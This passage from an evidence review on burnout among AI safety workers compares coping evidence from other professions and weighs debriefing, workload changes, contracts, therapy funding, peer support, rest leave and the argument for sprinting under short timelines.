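If people are distressed because those in power aren't acting, a meditation course doesn't address the cause. Steele recommends that leaders be open about what they are doing on climate and give staff a share in decisions, though the survey didn't test either. The weaker result for universities may be misleading when applied to AI safety, because a university contributes little to climate change, whereas an AI company builds the technology its safety staff are afraid of. Distrust of the employer could therefore matter much more at an AI company than at a university.

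### Activists and nuclear weapons experts

Research on activists relies largely on interviews. In 2015, Paul Gorski and Cher Chen published a study of 14 activists for social justice in education. According to a summary in The Society Pages, the activists felt guilty about looking after themselves or even talking about burnout, because the movement had a culture of martyrdom. Activists of colour also met racism inside the movement, which hastened their burnout. *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists*, based on interviews with 22 people from many American movements, describes the same culture of martyrdom. The 17 animal rights activists Gorski interviewed also named in-fighting and marginalisation within the movement as causes of their burnout.

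Gorski told Vice, in an interview for *When Dismantling Power Dismantles You Instead*, that activists feel an urgent need to change huge systems and burn out when change comes slowly. This is the stressor most like those in AI safety work, and many people with short timelines would recognise it.

The interviews record what activists believe about their own burnout, without a comparison group of people who avoided it. *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?* (Castiglione, Waltzer and colleagues, 2026) does have a comparison group. It compares interviews with 18 active and 17 former members of climate groups in California, all of them young volunteers. A sense of community was the most common reason for staying involved, but 94% of the former members had named it too. An interviewer who had met only the active members would have missed this, and might have concluded that community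 keeps people in the movement. More of those who stayed (78%) than of those who left (53%) complained of burnout or overwork.

With groups this small, chance could easily produce the gap in burnout. The gap is therefore not good evidence that burnout separates those who leave from those who stay, though burnout may still do harm. Castiglione and her colleagues found other, clearer differences. Former members described more conflict, weaker ties to the group and less agreement with its strategy, while those who stayed were more likely to believe that the group could make a difference.

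*Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria* cites an estimate that burnout affects 50–60% of activists, where burnout means that accumulated stress has made them cut back on their activism or stop, at least for a time. This definition is stricter than Greenberg's question, so the similarity to his 59% means little.

People can also easily blame activism for strain that comes from elsewhere. *Burnout among disability activists in England* (Adwan-Kamara, Fialho and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 disabled people who campaign or advise others, using a standard burnout questionnaire. The respondents were more exhausted than disengaged, but they attributed their burnout mainly to the barriers and prejudice they faced as disabled people, not to their activism. Cutting their campaign hours would have left most of those causes in place. A team lead in AI safety could likewise blame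 the work when someone's main problem is an expiring visa.

In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson described how staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, came to feel at ease with their work. Secrecy kept them from discussing it at home, they shared a belief that the weapons existed to prevent war, and successful test explosions gave them a sense of mastery over the bombs. An ethnography like this can explain how people in one place kept fear under control, but neither it nor an account of a single life, such as Rotblat's, shows how many people were distressed or which conditions went with more distress.

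In Gusterson's account, the beliefs that calmed weapons designers also made it easier for them to keep designing weapons. Someone at an AI company who copies their way of staying calm might feel better and stop asking whether the work is right. Nurses and aid workers hardly face this problem.

### How close each profession comes

The likeness ratings in this table are judgements about how people in each profession work. They are not measurements.

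| | Climate scientists | Public health staff | Nuclear weapons experts | Aid workers | Activists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main stressor | Constant exposure to the threat, public attacks, government inaction | Long hours, no time off | Building weapons that could destroy cities | Workload, little recognition, insecure surroundings | Urgency against slow change, guilt over rest, in-fighting |
| Reported protective factors | Distance, humour, interest in the science, work on solutions | Time off, employer support | Faith in deterrence, secrecy, sense of mastery | Social support, motivation | Belief that the group can succeed, shared identity |
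| Quality of evidence | Weak: Calabria and Marks mapped mixed sources without assessing them | Fair: Bryant-Genevier and colleagues and Koné and colleagues had huge samples, but self-selected ones | Weak on risk: Gusterson studied one laboratory and gives no rates | Best of the five: Lopes Cardozo and colleagues followed 212 people over time | Weak: small interview studies, of which Castiglione and colleagues had a comparison group |
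| Like AI safety in expecting catastrophe within years? | Partly: harm has begun and grows over decades | Partly: the emergency was immediate, but people expected it to end | Partly: war could come at any time, with no expected date | Little: the disaster has already happened | Partly: it depends on the cause |
| In having a small, closed community? | Partly: specialists know one another, but the field is large | Little: US state and local departments alone have nearly 250,000 staff | Strongly, especially in secret laboratories | Partly: teams live together, but postings end | Strongly |
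| In progress that is hard to see? | Partly: emissions are measurable, but one person's effect on them isn't | Partly: case counts are visible, prevented cases are not | Strongly: success is a war that never comes | Little: staff can count the people they feed | Strongly |
| In jobs inside the worrying industry? | Little | Little | Strongly for designers, less for arms controllers | Little | Little: most are outside and many are unpaid |

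The professions with better evidence on coping are the least like AI safety work. A cohort study and two large surveys cover aid workers and public health staff, whose work shares few of the four features with it. Weapons designers' work shares the most, but the evidence on their coping comes from observation and biography.

This matters less for some lessons than for others. Overwork probably tires people in much the same way whether they worry about a virus or AI, so a team can apply what public health staff report about working hours and time off with some confidence. But for living with the belief that one's own employer may cause a disaster, the nearest precedents offer ideas to try but no tested remedies.

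Rating a particular job is also better than rating the whole field. An operations manager at a small non-profit, who expects dangerous AI in 20 years and sees the results of good work every week, may have more in common with an aid agency's logistics officer than with a safety tester at an AI company.

### Why debriefing after trauma doesn't transfer

Psychological debriefing seems easy to borrow. It grew out of efforts to keep up soldiers' morale after combat, and in the 1980s it spread to police forces, banks and many other civilian organisations. A facilitator usually holds a single session of one to three hours in the days after a frightening event. In the standard version, people go over the facts, their thoughts and their emotions, in that order. The facilitator explains that such reactions are normal and helps them plan for what comes next. The head of an AI safety organisation might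 well consider holding a session after an alarming test result or a bitter resignation.

Research on psychological debriefing addresses a different stressor from the one most AI safety workers face. *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002), a review of trials for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, included only people who had gone through a traumatic event within the previous four weeks. Most AI safety workers have had no such event. They read, write, code and argue, and their fears are about the future. Exceptions include people who look at images of abuse when testing a model's filters and people who receive threats because of their work.

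The way debriefing works doesn't carry over either. It aims to help people process a memory by having them recall it in detail while someone reassures them that their reactions are normal. Researchers who lie awake over what a model might do in 2029 have no memory to process. Going over the feared event in detail would mean imagining it, which many of them already do too much.

Even where the stressor and the mechanism match, trials of debriefing found no benefit. Rose and her colleagues identified 15 trials and could pool data from nine. People who had an individual session were no less likely to develop PTSD than people who had none, and no less depressed or anxious. Between six and 13 months after the event, their PTSD symptoms were slightly worse, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (95% interval 0.01 to 0.50). In one trial, debriefing multiplied the odds of PTSD at one year by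 2.51 (interval 1.24 to 5.09). If 10% of people who weren't debriefed had PTSD by then, about 22% of those who were debriefed would have it.

The evidence of harm is not strong. It rests heavily on one trial, and Rose and her colleagues judged most of the trials to be of poor quality. Their conclusions also concern sessions with individuals, whereas employers often debrief whole groups. But an employer who makes people attend debriefing needs evidence of benefit. The reviewers found none and concluded that compulsory debriefing of trauma victims should stop.

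Professional bodies have taken the same view. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Psychological Debriefing for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* rates the treatment "No Research Support/Treatment is Potentially Harmful". NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, advised against it in its 2018 PTSD guideline. *Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder* (Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues, 2019) found some benefits from multi-session programmes, but the evidence was too uncertain to recommend them for everyone exposed to trauma.

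A practice can become popular without working because most people who are badly shaken after an accident or an assault recover without treatment, many within the first year. Someone who attended a session and felt better three months later would naturally credit the session, and so would the employer who paid for it. A remedy's popularity among its users is therefore poor evidence that it works.

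The closed community would make debriefing's problems worse. In a group session at a small AI safety organisation, people would describe their fears in front of colleagues who may later referee their applications. Those with most to lose would say little or feel exposed afterwards. Debriefing therefore fails on all four questions, and redesigning it would not help, because a team would have to remove the detailed retelling that the method depends on.

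The trials did not test sympathy from a friend or engineers' technical reviews of why an evaluation went wrong, so they are no reason to stop people talking to each other. When a member of staff goes through something traumatic, Rose and her colleagues suggest a "screen and treat" approach. In practice, the manager would offer practical help at once without pressing anyone to talk. Some weeks later, a clinician would check whether symptoms had persisted and treat those who needed it.

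The term "PTSD" can also make the trauma comparison misleading. In the CDC's 2021 survey, 36.8% of public health staff had symptoms of PTSD, but this was based on a six-item questionnaire, not a diagnosis, and the survey's list of "traumatic events or stressors" included feeling unappreciated and being overwhelmed by work. These symptoms were about twice as common among people who worked more than 60 hours a week (54.2%) as among those who worked 40 or fewer (27.3%). A fellowship manager who sees similar scores in an AI safety team should look at working hours before hiring a trauma specialist.

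## Improving working conditions and organizational support

A manager whose team scores high for exhaustion can change the work, for example by dropping a project or hiring a second tester. Alternatively, the manager can train people to cope with the work as it is, perhaps with a course in mindfulness (paying attention to the present moment without judging it). A course is easier to arrange because no deadlines have to change. Most of the relevant trials took place in hospitals and clinics.

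### What trials with doctors found

*Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* (Panagioti, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2017) pooled 20 comparisons covering 1,550 physicians, all but two of them from randomised trials. Programmes that changed the work lowered emotional exhaustion by 0.45 standard deviations relative to control groups (95% interval 0.28 to 0.62), while programmes that trained the physicians lowered it by 0.18 (0.03 to 0.32). On the exhaustion scale of the Maslach questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 54, these are drops of about four points and under two points from a control average of 17.9.

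The difference between the two kinds of programme was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). It comes from comparing separate trials rather than from randomly assigning doctors to a lighter workload or a course, and the trials also differed in their hospitals, doctors and length.

Only eight of the 20 comparisons tested changes to the work, and five of those were about shifts or workload. In one trial, hospital doctors worked in stretches of two weeks instead of four. In another, interns had five protected hours to sleep at night. AI safety researchers rarely work night shifts, so they can't copy these changes directly. A trial in 34 primary care clinics is closer to office work. The clinics improved communication, changed their workflow and ran projects to fix local problems. Exhaustion fell by 0.87 and 0.98 standard deviations in the trial's two comparisons, though the intervals were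 wide (0.14 to 1.60 for the first).

A programme can also be of both kinds. Panagioti and colleagues counted one set of discussion groups as a change to the work. The groups included mindfulness, but the hospital also gave doctors a paid hour every other week to attend. A fellowship that schedules a mindfulness class and removes an hour of other work likewise does both.

A newer review, whose subjects have more in common with AI safety fellows, suggests the opposite. *Individual and organizational interventions to reduce burnout in resident physicians* (Kiratipaisarl, Surawattanasakul and Sirikul, 2024) pooled 33 studies of 2,536 doctors in training, who are mostly young, on fixed terms and dependent on senior colleagues. Coaching and meditation lowered exhaustion by 0.25 standard deviations (0.11 to 0.40). Changes to the work had no significant effect on any of the three parts of burnout.

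This result doesn't show that training works better than organizational changes. In 16 of the 25 studies of individual programmes, the researchers compared trainees with themselves at an earlier date or with an earlier year's group. Some of those trainees would have recovered anyway, and those who dropped out may have been the worst off. In one study of communication workshops, 42 of 59 people dropped out. Only eight studies tested organizational changes, six of them to shift lengths or days off after a shift, and so few studies could easily miss a modest benefit. Kiratipaisarl and colleagues found a high risk of bias and judged the practical benefit of all the programmes to be small at best.

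More recent reviews include older trials than their publication dates suggest. *Prevention of burnout syndrome in physicians* (Krebs, Jung and Arrich, 2025) included 22 randomised trials, but its search ended in June 2022. *Individual-Focused Interventions for Physician Burnout* (Khan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covered studies up to December 2023 but left out programmes that change the work, so it could not compare those programmes with individual-focused ones.

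The trials therefore support a small benefit from training individuals and a larger but less certain one from changing the work. Surveys also suggest that working conditions matter. *Factors Associated With Burnout and Stress in Trainee Physicians* combined 48 studies of 36,266 trainees and found that those who reported bad conditions, such as excessive demands or a dysfunctional workplace, were about twice as likely to report burnout or stress. Most factors outside work were more weakly associated with either. These associations don't establish cause, but they suggest that a trial of shift lengths may have changed the wrong condition.

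### Wellbeing courses in British workplaces

AI safety organisations are more like offices than hospitals. *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (Fleming) used survey data on 46,336 workers in 233 British organisations. It found that people who had taken part in resilience training, mindfulness classes, wellbeing apps and similar programmes were no better off than colleagues who had not.

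People may sign up for such courses because they feel bad, in which case a course that lifted them to the level of their colleagues would look useless in this comparison. Fleming (2023), in *Estimating effects of individual-level workplace mental wellbeing interventions*, tried to deal with this in an earlier analysis of 27,919 workers. He matched participants with people in the same organisation who were similar in age, job level, working hours, existing mental health conditions and other characteristics. Mindfulness, coaching and time management training still made no visible difference. People who had taken resilience or stress management courses scored slightly worse, but this gap disappeared once he separated out those whom work stress had made unwell in the past year. Only volunteering was associated with better wellbeing, perhaps because happier people volunteer more.

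Matching accounts only for known differences, so unknown ones may still hide some benefit. But in the same survey, wellbeing was much more strongly linked to the job itself. Workers who understood their duties and had a say in how they did their tasks scored about one standard deviation higher on wellbeing. Bullying and unrealistic time pressure were linked to the largest deficits. Flexible hours and working from home had the weakest links of the conditions Fleming examined. Unhappy people may judge their jobs more harshly, which would exaggerate all of these links.

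### Organizational support among aid volunteers

Researchers who study aid work often ask about perceived organizational support, the belief that an organisation values people's contribution and cares about their wellbeing. In a survey of 409 volunteers of the Sudanese Red Crescent, those who felt more supported also felt less helpless and more able to handle problems. Those who felt less helpless had fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression. In the statistical model, feeling helpless and feeling able to handle problems accounted for the whole link between support and mental health.

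If that model is right, support helps by changing what people think they can do about a difficulty, a judgement Folkman and Lazarus called secondary appraisal. An employer who warmly thanks an overloaded researcher but keeps the deadline may not help much. But the volunteers were surveyed only once, so being in good health may have led them to view their organisation more favourably.

Unexpectedly, volunteers who reported more supervision felt less capable. Close supervision may undermine people's confidence, or supervisors may spend more time with those who are struggling. By contrast, *Impact of Crisis Line Volunteering on Mental Wellbeing and the Associated Factors*, a review, lists supervision and sufficient training as protective factors for people who answer crisis phone lines. It links burnout to frequent policy changes, new senior managers and rapid staff turnover. Small AI safety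 organisations that change strategy every few months share these burnout risks.

*Burdening and Protective Organisational Factors among International Volunteers in Greek Refugee Camps*, which relied on volunteers' own descriptions, found that helpful conditions included a good introduction to the work, autonomy, enough time to rest and someone in the organisation who was easy to reach. Organisations can provide all of these without a psychologist. The evidence for special programmes is weaker. *Mental health interventions for humanitarian volunteers* found some that looked promising, but the studies differed too much to establish which ones work.

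### Where individual programmes do help

Someone with a clinical disorder should get care at once and not wait for the employer to reorganise. Fleming studied courses meant for everyone, so those findings don't count against treating people who are ill. Decades of trials support psychotherapy and medication for depression and anxiety disorders.

A course can also help people who want one, but it shouldn't be expected to transform the organisation. Fleming mentions a mindfulness app that two British employers offered their staff, about 13% of whom took part. If those who use such an app improve by 0.25 standard deviations, the average improvement across all staff is 0.25 × 0.13, or about 0.03 standard deviations, which is too small for a manager to notice in a team survey.

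Individual programmes matter most for people who have no employer to help them. Independent researchers living on grants and former fellows applying for jobs have no line manager who can move a deadline.

For everyone else, it makes sense to address the causes of strain first and then help people with the strain that remains. An AI safety employer or fellowship could take the following steps in order, although no trial has tested the sequence.

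### First, workload and clear roles

The manager asks each person to list their commitments and estimate the hours, then removes or postpones work until the list fits the agreed working week. For each remaining task, the two of them write down what counts as finished and who decides. This takes perhaps an hour per person and addresses unclear duties and unrealistic time pressure, two of the conditions with strong links in Fleming's survey.

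The main drawback of reducing workloads is that some work doesn't get done. An evaluations team that drops one of its four projects this quarter has to tell a funder or partner, who may object. A fellowship can cut work more easily because it sets its own requirements. It can ask for one project and one talk, and drop the blog post, poster and weekly reading group.

In a small organisation, only one person may be able to run the finances or maintain the code. Reducing that person's workload may mean pausing a task or paying a contractor. Lighter workloads also tend to fill up again as new emergencies replace old projects. It helps to have a rule that whoever adds a task must name the one it replaces. The rule has to apply to the founder too, who usually adds the most tasks.

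### Second, managers who follow through

Residents in the 2026 Generator residency, a summer programme, worked at Constellation, an office shared by people from many of the main AI safety organisations. According to one participant's account, several residents were surprised by basic problems in working with more senior people, who left expectations unclear, communicated poorly and forgot things that weren't urgent. Some of these senior people were unreliable day to day, although they were excellent in a crisis.

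The participant suspects that a field concerned with very high stakes rewards people for rushing to emergencies and gives less credit for routine management. This hypothesis is based on one summer in one intense setting, and bad managers exist everywhere. The account also describes a resident who burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional career. Workload alone did not seem to explain the burnout, because the resident already struggled to separate work from the rest of life, so better management would probably have solved only part of the problem.

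A manager with six direct reports who gives each an hour a week, plus half an hour for notes and promised follow-up, spends nine hours a week on this, almost a quarter of a 40-hour week. Organisations often promote their best researcher to manager without reducing their research load, so the managing gets done in the evenings or not at all. If nobody wants to give up that much research, it is better to hire someone whose main job is managing.

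Newcomers who have spent ten years in a law firm or a security team will notice weak management faster than people who joined the field at 19. They may also resent it if nobody uses what they know. The crisis-line review reports that volunteers felt unappreciated when the organisation ignored skills they already had.

In a team of five, a person with a bad manager often has nobody else to go to, because the manager is also the founder. Staff can go to a board member instead if they know the person's name and can call without asking permission. Fellowships should give each fellow a contact who is not their research mentor, since the mentor will write their reference.

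### Third, longer contracts and earlier answers

Short contracts are common in AI safety, as the job data showed. Longer ones would let fellows stop writing applications at night, because they would know where next year's salary was coming from. This reasoning is the only support for longer contracts, since none of the trials above tested them.

Extending fellowships is expensive. At the $5,000 a month that MATS advertised, giving 30 fellows two more months would cost $300,000 in stipends, not counting housing and computing. The same money would cover ten-week stipends for about 26 additional people. Funders tend to favour adding people because they can count a new cohort at once, while it takes years to see whether someone stayed in the field and did good work. For a fairer comparison, funders could ask programmes to report where their fellows are after two years and how they are doing.

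Programmes can remove much of the uncertainty with little effort. A ten-week programme can announce in week one when it will decide on extensions and what the decision depends on, then give everyone an answer by week seven. Fellows it turns down still have three weeks of income and access to their mentors while they look for something else.

A non-profit with nine months of funding can't honestly offer a two-year contract. It can tell staff how many months of funding remain, update the figure every quarter and set aside two months' pay for each person in case the next grant fails. Longer contracts don't create permanent jobs, and they can keep people in roles that don't suit them, so staff should be able to leave early without repaying anything.

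### Fourth, paid and confidential care

Even a well-run organisation will have staff who need treatment, and some of them can't afford it. At an assumed $200 a session, 12 sessions cost $2,400 per person. If ten of 30 fellows used all 12, the programme would pay $24,000.

If staff at a small organisation submit receipts for therapy, the person who approves expenses will learn who is seeing a therapist. An employer can protect their privacy by paying everyone the same health allowance without asking for receipts, though the allowance may be taxable. It can also pay a provider a flat fee and agree to receive no names. Staff of AI companies face further limits on what they can tell a therapist (see the section on working inside the industry).

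The wait for a therapist can also last longer than a short programme, such as a ten-week fellowship. Fellows who move for the programme may lose their current therapist, since American therapists generally need a licence in the state where the client is. The programme should reserve appointments before the fellows arrive and tell them early enough to make their own arrangements.

Many fellowships now employ a community health manager to look after participants' welfare. These managers can spot problems and direct participants to help, but they usually aren't counsellors and often only have time to react once something has gone wrong.

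### Fifth, trained peer support

Peer support costs less than care from clinicians, and peers are easier to find. Rethink Wellbeing, a non-profit with roots in the effective altruism community, runs groups in which peers guide one another through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which targets unhelpful habits of thought and behaviour. The groups are currently free for participants because a grant from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund covers the cost. The next round should start in November 2026, with AI safety workers among the main target groups. Rethink Wellbeing has also considered offering the groups through employers as a staff benefit.

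Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead says results from earlier groups suggest a gain of four to eight productive hours a week. This is the provider's own claim, and those groups consisted of effective altruists and other ambitious people who want to do good, not AI safety workers in particular. Some participants would probably have recovered without the exercises. Rethink Wellbeing could test this by assigning places by lottery whenever a round has more applicants than places, then comparing participants with applicants still waiting to start.

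As with debriefing, a small employer should not run such a group among its own staff, because they would have to confide in colleagues. Peers also need training in when to stop, and the guide needs to know which clinician to call if someone mentions suicidal thoughts.

### Why so few people contact the coaches and therapists

The community doesn't seem to lack providers. The EA Mental Health Navigator, a directory for effective altruists, lists about 80, and an online channel for coaches and therapists has 122 members. Yet one coach with almost five years of professional experience has had only about a dozen enquiries from the community outside conferences, and took on fewer than half of them. The coach admits to doing little marketing, and one person's experience may not be typical. Still, so few enquiries seem odd given how many of Greenberg's respondents reported burnout.

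Some people have never heard of the services. Rethink Wellbeing advertises mainly on forums, in Slack channels and through organisations where it knows someone, and it considers this limited reach its main obstacle. Others have looked and found nothing suitable. One person in the field who was searching for a therapist did not find the existing directories very helpful, and would like a vetted network of clinicians who have worked with AI safety clients.

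There is probably a third group who know about the help but don't seek it. Exhausted people put off emailing strangers, and people with chronic strain may not think it's serious enough for therapy. Fear of falling behind kept many American public health staff from taking time off, and it could also keep people from spending an hour a week with a coach.

These explanations call for different remedies. A fellowship can reach the first group in ten minutes on the opening day, and a vetted list would help the second. For the third, the programme could book every fellow a first appointment during working hours and let anyone cancel without giving a reason. Before paying for another directory, a funder should ask people who scored high on a symptom questionnaire why they haven't sought help. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, has a call for proposals that may cover new services.

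### How much lost output is worth recovering

By one estimate, mental health problems reduce the AI safety workforce's output by 6 to 7%, with an 80% interval of about 3 to 13%. An AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, produced the estimate. The person who published it had only skimmed the model's report, but found the conclusion reasonable and guessed that the true loss was larger. The estimate is therefore a rough guess, useful mainly for judging what size of budget might make sense.

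For 30 fellows who work all year, a loss of 6 to 7% is

30 × 0.06 = 1.8 to 30 × 0.07 = 2.1,

or about two person-years a year. The wider interval of 3 to 13% gives 0.9 to 3.9, so about one to four. If the programme lasts ten weeks, the same 30 people supply 300 weeks of work and lose 18 to 21 of them.

No remedy would recover the whole loss. If better conditions recovered a quarter of the two person-years, that half person-year would be worth $30,000 at a stipend of $60,000 a year, or $1,000 per fellow. The wider interval gives $450 to $1,950 per fellow. On these figures, the $24,000 for therapy could pay for itself, but two more months of stipend for everyone could not. Longer contracts would have to be justified by keeping people in the field or by the extra research they do in those months. The stipend also understates the value of a fellow's time, because the programme pays for mentors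 and computing as well.

Rethink Wellbeing's four to eight hours would be 10 to 20% of a 40-hour week, which is more than the estimated average loss. Both figures could be right only if the people who join its groups are much worse off than the average worker.

A remedy might also reduce output along with strain if it weakened people's belief that the stakes are high, because that belief may drive both. Clearer roles and reliable managers don't weaken it, which is another reason to start with them.

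## Setting limits on work when time seems short

A shorter task list can free an evening but doesn't guarantee rest. Difficulty switching off was the most common complaint in Greenberg's survey, and it can last for hours after people stop working.

### Why a free evening may not restore anyone

Psychologists explain recovery with the effort–recovery model, in which work activates body and mind, and this activation subsides once the demands stop. If people keep thinking about work, it subsides late or not at all. *Unable to Switch Off* points out that constant access to messages can also delay it. *A Meta-Analysis on Antecedents and Outcomes of Detachment from Work* (Wendsche and Lohmann-Haislah, 2017) describes how someone may then sleep badly, start the next day tired, and either make more mistakes or work harder to avoid them. Over time, the lack of recovery builds up and can damage their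 health.

Time off restores people only if they detach psychologically, which means not working and not thinking about work. A researcher who stops work at six but spends dinner rehearsing an argument with a reviewer hasn't detached.

Wendsche and Lohmann-Haislah pooled 91 samples with 38,124 employees. People who detached more from work in the afternoons and evenings were less exhausted (a correlation of −0.36) and less fatigued (−0.42), and they slept better (0.30). Detachment was associated with only about 13% of the variation in exhaustion. Exhaustion may also reduce detachment, because tired people may find it harder to stop worrying. The correlation between detachment and sleep was only 0.17 in diary studies, compared with 0.39 in one-off surveys.

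Detachment may also have a downside. It was very weakly linked to better performance of assigned tasks (0.09), but people who detached more were slightly less creative (−0.11). The creativity result rests on five studies, though it fits the experience of researchers whose best ideas come outside working hours.

The effect of thinking about work after hours seems to depend on the kind of thought. *My Mind is Working Overtime* points out that people may fail to detach because a question interests them or because a quarrel at work upset them. In the meta-analysis, the correlation between detachment and exhaustion was −0.53 in studies that asked about negative thoughts, though there were only three of these, and −0.35 in studies that asked neutrally. Pleasant thoughts about work had almost no link with mood. So a researcher who enjoys sketching an experiment on a Sunday walk probably needn't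 stop unless doing so makes them start to dread Monday.

Detachment was also more closely linked to workload and time pressure (−0.28) than to hours worked (−0.17). If a manager sends everyone home at five without moving any deadlines, people may just worry at home instead of at work.

### Courses, an app and holidays

People can learn to detach from work, at least to some extent. A meta-analysis of 34 programmes, with 3,725 participants, found that the programmes raised detachment by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. Longer and more intensive programmes worked better, as did those that changed people's judgement of what is at stake (primary appraisal).

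That finding is awkward for AI safety, where the stakes may be as high as the person thinks. But a trainer doesn't have to dispute someone's view of AI to ask whether anything important depends on answering a particular message tonight. The programmes also helped more when people were older or already had poor health or trouble recovering. A course for a whole cohort of 25-year-olds would therefore probably do less than one for the fellows who say they can't switch off. So far, Sinval, van Veldhoven and colleagues (2025) have published only the plan for a fuller review of recovery programmes, *Interventions for improving recovery from work*.

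A more recent trial, *Effectiveness of the mobile application Holidaily in reducing work-related rumination* (Thomsen, Syrek and colleagues, 2026), tested a cheaper method, a phone app that encouraged restful activities from two weeks before a holiday until after it. The researchers randomly assigned 190 workers who brooded about work to the app or a waiting list. Two weeks after returning, the app group scored 0.67 standard deviations lower on brooding than the waiting group. Their scores had fallen 22% since before the holiday, compared with 7% in the waiting group. However, participants knew which group they were in and rated themselves, and the researchers had developed the app. The waiting group then got the app too, so nobody knows how long the advantage lasted.

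Researchers disagree about how long the benefits of a holiday last. *I need a vacation* (2025), by Ryan Grant, Beth Buchanan and Kristen Shockley, pooled 32 studies and found a large gain in wellbeing. Reynolds (2025) reports in *Holiday benefits last longer than we thought* that wellbeing was still raised 21 days after people returned, and that the researchers estimate the benefit could last up to 43 days. *We Continue to Recover Through Vacation!* pooled 13 studies covering 1,428 people and found a gain of only 0.25 standard deviations, which had gone by the second week back, according to a summary by Thomsen and colleagues.

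On either estimate, the benefit of a summer holiday is gone by November, so several breaks spread over the year look better than one long one, especially since Reynolds reports that wellbeing falls faster after longer holidays. Mentally detaching from work was the holiday activity most strongly linked with wellbeing.

### Rest leave in aid organisations

Some aid organisations schedule breaks every few weeks. Under the United Nations' *Rest and recuperation* (2018), international staff in dangerous or very hard postings get five consecutive days off, plus travel time, every six, eight or 12 weeks. The worse the conditions, the shorter the interval. From July to September 2026, the ICSC's *Four-week Rest and Recuperation cycle* allowed leave every four weeks in Gaza, Port-au-Prince and a number of other places. (The ICSC is the commission that oversees conditions of service across the UN.)

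The days don't come out of annual leave, and the UN pays for the journey. Staff can't save up the leave, and they lose it if they choose not to go within 30 days of qualifying. The stated aims include health and good performance on return. UNDP's *Rest and Recuperation* calls the leave "an investment in productivity and wellness".

There appears to be no published evaluation of whether rest leave is worthwhile. Curling and Simmons's *Stress and staff support strategies for international aid work* reports a 2009 survey of 3,668 staff at an organisation that gave rest leave to international staff but not to national staff. In emergency postings, 65% of the international staff found their workload stressful, compared with 52% of the national staff. This doesn't show that the leave fails, because international staff generally held more senior posts and were less likely to live with their families.

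Rest leave transfers only partly to AI safety work, because it takes people away from shelling and curfews but doesn't stop a researcher from worrying about a model. Its fixed schedule looks more useful. Most of the American public health staff who couldn't take time off felt guilty or feared falling behind, while few lacked permission. If leave is scheduled in advance and expires if unused, people don't have to decide that they deserve it.

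An AI safety organisation could close for a four-day weekend every eight weeks. If everyone is away at once, nobody returns to a pile of messages from colleagues. The closures would take up 13 working days a year, about 5% of the total. A team that tests models on a company's release schedule would have to stagger its days off and would lose some of the benefit.

### When everything is urgent

AI safety workers may have more in common with aid organisations' office staff than with their field staff. Jachens, Houdmont and Thomas (2018), in *Work-related stress in a humanitarian context*, interviewed 58 people at the Geneva headquarters of a UN-aligned organisation. Employees described a permanent "emergency mode" in which every deadline was urgent. One found it hard to switch off because people in need could suffer if a decision came late. Some said that setting their own limits helped them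 cope, including one who had learned to tell colleagues that "your urgency is not my urgency". These are people's own accounts, and the sample may have missed the worst cases because some people were too busy to be interviewed.

Activist groups have tried to change the culture that makes rest look like a lack of commitment, which Gorski's interviewees called a culture of martyrdom. One attempt is the Beyond Burnout programme in Psychology for Safe Climate's *The Climate & Nature Movement*. It offers training and facilitated conversations called Climate Cafés, and treats burnout as a problem with the movement rather than with individuals. The organisation gives no evaluation of the programme and no source for its claim that 43% of climate workers report symptoms of burnout. Its view that the movement is at fault is plausible, but an AI safety team has no evidence that this programme would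 help.

The culture of overwork may be partly a contest for status. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenberg described people competing over who can work themselves the hardest, even past the point where anyone admires it. A founder who sends messages at midnight sets the standard for that contest, regardless of the written policy on working hours.

### The argument for sprinting

The strongest reason to reject all of this advice is that time may be short. If AI will transform the world within two years, an hour of safety work now could be worth more than any later hour, and protecting one's health for 2040 is a weak reason to leave that work undone. Rescue crews work through the night during a flood, and nobody expects them to maintain a work–life balance while they do. On this view, the lessons of other professions come from people who expected to work for a whole career, and someone with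 short timelines shouldn't pace themselves as if they had that long.

Greenberg compares altruists to Olympic athletes, who rest because constant strain would make them lose. But athletes know the date of their race and give full effort that day. His comparison supports pacing only if the work will last longer than a person can sustain full effort.

An invented example makes the disagreement more precise. A steady worker produces one month's normal output every month. A sprinter works at 120% of normal for nine months, then collapses to 40% for three. Over the year the sprinter produces

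9 × 1.2 + 3 × 0.4 = 10.8 + 1.2 = 12 months of output,

exactly as much as the steady worker. If the deadline falls at month nine, so that nothing done later makes a difference, the sprinter has produced 10.8 months of output and the steady worker nine. If the deadline comes later and the collapse lasts six months, the sprinter has 13.2 months of output after 15 months and is 1.8 behind.

But nobody knows the deadline. The table shows the sprinter's average lead over the steady worker, in months of normal output. In the last two columns, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the period. Sprinters who recover return to 100% of normal output.

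| What happens after month nine | Deadline at month nine | Some time in the next 18 months | Some time in the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months at 40% | +1.8 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Six months at 40% | +1.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Twelve months at 40% | +1.8 | 0.0 | −2.6 |
| The sprinter leaves and nobody takes over | +1.8 | −0.9 | −8.6 |

Even someone certain that the deadline will come within three years, a short timeline by most standards, would lose by sprinting if the collapse that followed lasted six months. Believing that the next few years are decisive is therefore not enough to justify overwork. The deadline must also come before the collapse, or the collapse must be short.

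How long a collapse lasts matters most, and there is little evidence on it. Psychology for a Safe Climate puts the median time lost at 34 weeks per claim, apparently a compensation claim, but again gives no source. People who file claims are also likely to be among the worst affected. Some people can probably work at 120% for years without collapsing, and for them the argument for sprinting succeeds. It's hard to know in advance who they are, and people who have never collapsed may be too confident.

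The example also leaves out when the output matters. Early results are worth more if other researchers build on them, which favours the sprint. But if the most dangerous models arrive in month ten, the sprinter will be at 40% when their judgement is most needed. It's also uncertain whether longer hours would raise output by 20%, since people work more slowly when tired.

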